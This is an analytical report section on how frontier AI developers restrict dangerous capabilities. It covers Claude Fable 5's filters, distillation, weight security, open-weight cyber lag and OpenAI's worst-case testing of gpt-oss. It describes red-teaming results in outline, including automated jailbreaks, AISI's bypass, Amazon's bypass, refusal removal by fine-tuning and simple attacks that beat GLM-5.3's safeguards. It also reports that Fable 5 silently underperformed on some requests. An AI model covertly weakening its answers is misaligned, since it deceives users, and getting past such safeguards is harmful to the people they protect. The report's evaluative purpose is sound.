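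Tests of filters usually leave out the effect of banning users. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, and a real service might have closed some of those accounts. But a provider that bans people too readily will also lose toxicologists and security researchers, whose normal work looks much like an attack.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

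A developer can also decide who gets to use a model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a software flaw and building an exploit, a working means of attacking through the flaw, as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025,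 with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. But Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

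The main argument for a delay is that attackers with the same model could turn known flaws into exploits faster. Epoch AI expects that defenders would then have to install fixes much sooner to avoid more break-ins. A few months of restricted access gives defenders time to prepare. It is hard to tell how much they gain during that time from the model itself and how much from the extra spending.

Anthropic chose which organisations got this time first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. A good reason to start with them is that a fix to a popular browser or cloud service protects everyone who uses it. But a small company or a town's water utility can't use the model to search its own software for flaws, and has to wait for fixes from others. Big companies also learn how to use the model before their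 competitors do. Vetting many small organisations and giving them access would be fairer, but each additional user is another possible source of leaks.

### The public launch of Claude Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called it the company's first model of this class for general use. Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could offer one model to two groups on different terms.

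Fable 5's additional filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model or build rival frontier models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get an error unless they choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Sending requests to a weaker model does less harm when the filters make a mistake, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, and it gives an attacker only the help Opus 4.8 would have given anyway.

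That difference in ability was large. On a test of building exploits for flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. When Anthropic ran the test on Fable 5, the filters interrupted 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do some of the work first.

Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to get models to complete simpler hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards led to two successes on single tasks and no universal jailbreak. The contestants couldn't automate their attacks, so the result is less reassuring than the number of attempts suggests.

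The UK government's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a method for getting Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working on it when the model launched. These testers are among the best in the world, and they were free to keep trying. The results suggest that the filters would stop most criminals and slow down a skilled team. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to fix any weaknesses such experts found.

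### Legitimate users who get blocked

Anthropic made the filters deliberately broad to launch sooner. They blocked many requests that were probably harmless, the company reasoning that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported the company's early estimate that at most one session in 20 involved a switch to the weaker model. Cunningham's filters, which covered a much narrower range of subjects, refused one request in 2,000.

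The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, which cut switches over biology by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or biology homework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so the scientists with the most to gain from a stronger model still couldn't use it for professional biology research or drug development. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1, as part of a release meant to address customers' concerns.

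Users objected even more to a safeguard they couldn't see. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI models, without telling the user (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected only 0.03% of traffic, but users couldn't tell whether a poor answer was one of those cases. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) linked to a Wired report in which the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to test, but it also gives honest users a reason to distrust the answers.

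### Patches and withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped this technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. A patch like this works on the methods the provider knows about, and a series of patches can gradually make the service worse for everyone.

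The bypass may not have justified that sacrifice. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including one that anyone can download, could produce the same demonstration. If those results hold, the technique gave attackers almost no additional ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though other researchers can check it with the same models. The company has since proposed that the industry rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it in an attack, and how easy it is to find.

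As a last resort, a developer that keeps the weights can withdraw the model. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US export order that barred foreign nationals from using them. It couldn't keep the models running for Americans alone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Until then, everyone who had built their work around it had to do without it. Users also kept whatever they had learned from the models before the shutdown.

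### Fine-tuning services

Customers have used paid fine-tuning services to weaken the refusals of closed models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues from this that restricting open-weight models is misdirected, because the deeper problem is fine-tuning itself, which most commercial providers offer. If customers can remove a closed model's refusals, keeping its weights private might seem to achieve little.

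Besides screening the training examples, the provider can still test the customised model before anyone uses it and keep running its filters alongside the model. It also knows who paid for the customisation and can monitor how they use the result. If these measures fail, it can delete the customised model or stop offering the service, and the customer will have no copy to keep using.

A provider that screens fine-tuning data only for dangerous text will miss some cases, because harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, which might make a probe trained on the original model less accurate, so the provider would have to check the probe's accuracy on each customised version. Testing every version properly is expensive, and a company that earns money from the service may be tempted to skimp on it.

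Gomes's argument is strongest against a provider that sells fine-tuning of a dangerous model with little supervision. Such a provider gives up much of the protection of keeping the weights. But it can offer fine-tuning only on weaker models, or only to customers it has vetted, and it can tighten these limits later if they prove too loose.

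## How withheld capabilities still spread

A developer that keeps its weights private controls its own model, but other people can still get the same capability. They can steal or leak the weights, train another model on the original model's answers, or independently build and publish an equally capable model. Restrictions therefore only delay the spread of a capability, and the fastest of these routes determines for how long. Theft could end the delay overnight, and security measures can't prevent independent development, which takes months.

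### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and users started sharing copies directly with one another. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but by then there were too many copies to recall.

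Meta had sent complete copies of the weights to many people, so only one of them had to pass the files on, and nobody had to break into Meta's systems. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Something similar happened to Mistral, which confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. Vetted users who get only a login can't leak the weights this way.

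LLaMA was too weak for the leak to cause a catastrophe, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone who accepted its licence download the next version. The leak is better evidence of how quickly model files spread than of how much harm results.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers that withhold their weights still have to protect them from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

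| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, a well-resourced terrorist group, corporate spies or a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
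| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers identified 38 kinds of attack, including stolen credentials, software flaws, compromised equipment from suppliers, physical break-ins and bribed or threatened staff. An attacker can choose among them, so a developer with excellent software security and careless hiring may be no safer than one that is careless about both. The researchers thought no developer could yet reach level 5, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

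Level 3 matters most for keeping weights from rogue actors. The two higher levels address theft by states, many of which could build a capable model anyway. But a state that stole weights might guard its copy badly or give it to an allied group, so criminals and terrorists could still get the weights even if the developer stopped them from stealing the weights directly.

Developers' commitments are uneven. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, but did not specify a security level. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it began applying a standard meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most insiders, roughly RAND's level 3. The standard does not cover the most sophisticated insiders or state operations that specifically target the company.

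One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice. Compression would shorten this, but a frontier model's size still helps its defenders.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, and level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Level 2 seems too low for the biological risk, because by RAND's definitions it would not reliably stop a well-resourced terrorist group.

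### Why a model's answers carry its capability

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights. Soon after LLaMA's release, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did, and the project cost less than $600. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model is called distillation.

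Distillation works because the weights only affect users through the answers they produce. For each prompt x, the developer collects an answer y from the teacher and adjusts the student to make that answer more likely. The training minimises the average of

−log π_S(y | x)

where π_S(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the answer y. This average is lowest when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A student that gives each answer half the time has an average loss of 0.69, while one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. With enough examples and a large enough network, the student comes to behave like the teacher on similar prompts, even though its weights may be completely different numbers.

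The teacher's answers also save the student's developer from paying for many failed attempts. Models learn to solve hard problems partly by trial and error. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer needs about 1,000 attempts to get one good solution to train it on. A teacher that succeeds half the time provides one every two attempts on average.

The Chinese company DeepSeek measured this benefit with its own models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model with 32 billion weights by trial and error, and the model solved 47.0% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same starting model on answers from its much larger R1, it solved 72.6%.

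A student model learns little about subjects that the teacher model refuses to discuss. But it doesn't have to learn to refuse, because its developer chooses the training examples and can leave out the teacher's refusals. A company could therefore distil a carefully protected model into one with few protections, and publish it.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

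In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is a standard technique, but the American complaint is mainly that Chinese companies used other firms' services without permission and on a large scale.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the companies' training data, but some indirect evidence exists.

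Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may show both how capabilities spread between models and how filters can limit that spread. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* observes that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on building exploits. One would expect this of a model trained on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking. If Kimi K3 was trained this way, the filters helped keep the capability from spreading to other models as well as to users.

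However, a company that had put less effort into hacking ability would get the same pattern of scores. The timing also limits how much of Kimi K3 could come from Fable 5. Because of the shutdown in June, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out on July 16. That is enough time to collect many answers and fine-tune on them, but not to build most of a frontier model.

The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

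GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, is harder to explain by distillation alone. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Such trial and error can teach a model things that a teacher model would refuse to reveal. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but blocking it completely would not stop their progress.

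### How the UK measured the gap

The most useful measure of independent development is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. That is how long a developer's safeguards can limit access to a capability before anyone can download a comparable model, whether or not its developer used distillation.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind closed models in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their release dates.

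It used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little security training might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

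The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few ranges. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task, rather than because it can't do the next step.

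The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than an older, weaker Claude model, so its lower price didn't necessarily make it better value. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker on a small budget could therefore afford many more attempts with V4-Pro.

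AISI did not adapt the open-weight models to maximize their performance, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do. It also warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether these models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next model that might close the gap. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

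*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the same 32-step range and ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target by running any code on it. The table gives the assessment's results, with the more precise ExploitBench scores that The Decoder reported.

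| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the American models. Its failure on all 41 of the hardest goals is unlikely to be bad luck. If the tasks were independent and Kimi K3 could achieve code execution on 7% of such flaws, it would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

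Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, so low reliability is only a partial protection. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders. The test range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

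Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. An ordinary user in July would therefore have found a smaller difference in practical help than the table suggests.

The institutes call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a small selection of tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

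### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately, on both hacking and overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, including one for hacking that Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of general ability. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results from 17 tests, eight of them private.

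| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; all abilities | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, on public tests; on private tests | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |

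Much of the difference arises because the tests measure different skills. A company can build a model that is good at ordinary programming and mathematics without giving it much practice at hacking. The lag in one field is therefore a poor guide to the lag in another, and AISI says its results don't apply beyond hacking.

The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted back from. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. By December 3, no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly.

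This may account for some of the difference between the two estimates for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's result as a comparison with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If they are counting back from October, GLM-5.3 had already been out for about seven weeks, and its lag at release was closer to five months, which is well within AISI's range.

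Researchers also disagree about which closed models to count. Raschka includes only models that the public could use, which leaves out Mythos Preview, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Including restricted models makes the lag longer. Restricted models belong in the comparison when the question is how long a developer can keep a capability from rogue actors.

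Public tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train on the published questions or choose methods that do well on them, whether deliberately or not. This is harder with private tests, which may be why the LessWrong post found that open-weight models lag about four months further behind on those. AISI's hacking tests and expert-built ranges are also harder to prepare for than a published benchmark.

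A lag in months also doesn't show how much less the trailing model can do. When progress is slow, a model six months behind might be almost as useful as the leader. But after a jump like the one in April 2026, it might fail at the tasks that worry people most, as Kimi K3 did with code execution.

Many rogue actors also can't run the largest open-weight models themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People without specialised hardware therefore wait somewhat longer for a given capability, unless they can rent the hardware.

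### Did open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. With the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, a comparable open-weight model would appear between August 7 and November 7, 2026. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would appear between October 7, 2026 and February 7, 2027.

In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Kimi K3's one success in July was close to the April result, but it did not achieve code execution, so it does not match Mythos Preview.

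In August, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Anthropic later tested the released model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

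If they are right, the head start lasted less than five months. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had a reason to portray its caution as justified. Epoch AI's estimate does not settle whether they are right. Counting back 6 to 7 months from October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, which could be before or after the Mythos Preview announcement. Counting back the same interval from GLM-5.3's release in August gives a date around February, which would make GLM-5.3 weaker than Mythos Preview.

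The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new ranges with better security than the older ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed the hardest range. Each success cost about $42, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

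There were too few attempts to establish which model is better, but the results suggest the two are close. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore very probably matches Mythos Preview too, although AISI did not compare them directly here.

Open-weight models had caught up by November 4 at the latest, 211 days after the announcement, which is just inside the range AISI's July estimate implies. The lag behind Mythos 5 was shorter, at 148 days. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the hacking ability anyone can download has risen.

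Closed models have since improved. Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed the hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

### What a head start of several months is worth

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that restriction had become pointless. He wrote that freely available models had caught up with restricted ones, and that intelligence-sharing partners including the United States and Britain no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious users. He was right that the restriction would be temporary. But the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, failed every code-execution task in the July tests, so defenders still had at least two months left.

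Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it.

A head start of 211 days is plenty of time for software that updates itself. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so each could issue 30 in that time. The head start does little for power and water companies unless they already have a plan for installing updates and the money to carry it out, because they may put off updates that could interrupt service.

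Publishing fixes also becomes more dangerous once attackers have a comparable model, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack in under two days from fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. With weekly updates, a user could be exposed for five days or more. The same approach failed against Chrome. Fixes that defenders publish during the head start are less risky, because fewer attackers can exploit them before users receive them.

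A head start helps much less in biology. The fastest vaccine development in history, for COVID-19, took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine. That is about four months longer than the 211-day head start, and it doesn't include the time needed to vaccinate most of the world. The previous record was about four years.

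Vaccine developers also need to know which pathogen they are facing, whereas software companies can look for flaws before anyone attacks. Withholding a model for seven months therefore doesn't give vaccine developers seven months to work on the right vaccine. That time is more useful for measures that work against many pathogens, such as screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater and stockpiling protective equipment.

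The length of the head start in biology is also less certain, because AISI's estimate covers only hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. If a lag of a few months is typical, governments can't wait for a dangerous closed model to appear before they start building defences that take years.

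## Testing a model without its refusals before release

A developer can't recall published weights, so before release it needs to know what the model could do with its refusals removed. Testing the finished model, which still refuses, doesn't show this.

A model can score very differently with and without its refusals. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on long written questions about making biological weapons. The finished model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had altered to comply and trained further in biology scored above the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

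### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts. For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tried to estimate the worst a capable attacker could do with the weights. Its researchers wanted to know how the model compared with existing ones and how much an attacker could improve it after release.

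OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker would be far more capable than one with only the $200 that was enough to undo Llama 2's refusals in 2023. The researchers acted as the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They removed nearly all its refusals with little loss of general ability, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. OpenAI described the methods only in outline and did not release the altered models.

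OpenAI chose four of the biology tests. Most of their questions were harmless stand-ins for the hard steps in making a weapon, such as working out why an experiment had failed. For one test, experts wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online. Twelve biologists with doctorates answered questions about these protocols for comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

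To test the model's cybersecurity skills, OpenAI used puzzles from hacking competitions, ranging from high-school to professional level. It also used five simulated networks on which the model had to carry out a whole attack.

### Results in biology and hacking

The researchers compared the altered biology model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The table gives the results on OpenAI's four tests.

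| Skill tested | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about making biological weapons | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

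On SecureBio's tests, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The comparison with o3 may have the opposite bias. In the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which was not available to the public, to represent the most that an attacker could extract from a closed model by getting past its safeguards. If those safeguards work fairly well, attackers get less from o3 in practice, and a downloadable model of similar ability adds more danger than the scores suggest.

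The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the competition puzzles, and no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and abandoned promising approaches too early.

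An attacker can try more than once, however, and OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network probably couldn't.

### The decision to release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the danger level called High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that lets them create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. These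 findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

The argument was reasonable for hacking, where even o3 was well below High, but weaker for biology. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI began treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The company's best systems were therefore near the threshold, and the altered gpt-oss was about as good as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so a small error in the estimate could have changed the conclusion.

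OpenAI's researchers wrote that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new methods. The leading open-weight models are now far better at hacking than o3 was, so a developer that repeated the test today might not get the same reassuring result.

### What outsiders may add later

Even a developer's best test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because an outsider may have better data or a method unknown at release. OpenAI lists several ways its own test might have fallen short. Its hacking data included many puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software, and each model worked alone with simple tools, whereas other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several models.

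Most of the altered biology model's improvement came from removing its refusals and giving it web access, rather than from teaching it more biology. A later attacker wouldn't need to teach the model much more biology if better search tools became available.

OpenAI had also cut some biology data sets to about half their size before training gpt-oss, and an attacker might try to train the model on the missing material. The company found little sign that this would help. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had trained on more of this data, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

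A developer can allow for later progress by requiring a margin between its test results and its red line. If the red line is a score of 70 and the developer's own best attempt reaches 68, it can publish the weights only by assuming that nobody will ever add two points. The right margin is hard to choose because it depends on methods nobody has invented yet. Casper and colleagues nevertheless consider tests of altered models necessary for judging open-weight risk, and even a rough lower bound on what an altered model can do is much more informative than a refusal rate.

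### The rising baseline

Comparing a new model with those already available is sensible, because withholding something people can get elsewhere achieves little. But each release adds to what is available, which raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

Suppose that a score of 70 on some test marks serious danger and the best open-weight model scores 50. Every two months a different company publishes a model that scores 3 points higher than the last. The baseline after n releases is

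50 + 3n

The best available score reaches 68 after six releases and 71 after the seventh, so open-weight models cross the danger line in 14 months. No company has raised the score by more than 3 points. An increase that small could easily look like no difference, because OpenAI reports margins of error of several points on some of its tests.

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's researchers warned that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually bring open models to a dangerous level. An absolute limit would stop the series above at the seventh model. But developers would have to agree on what 70 means in terms of real harm, which is much harder than checking whether one model beats another.

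### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which combines comparisons of this kind with a more absolute check. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosting a model and releasing its weights now need separate approvals.

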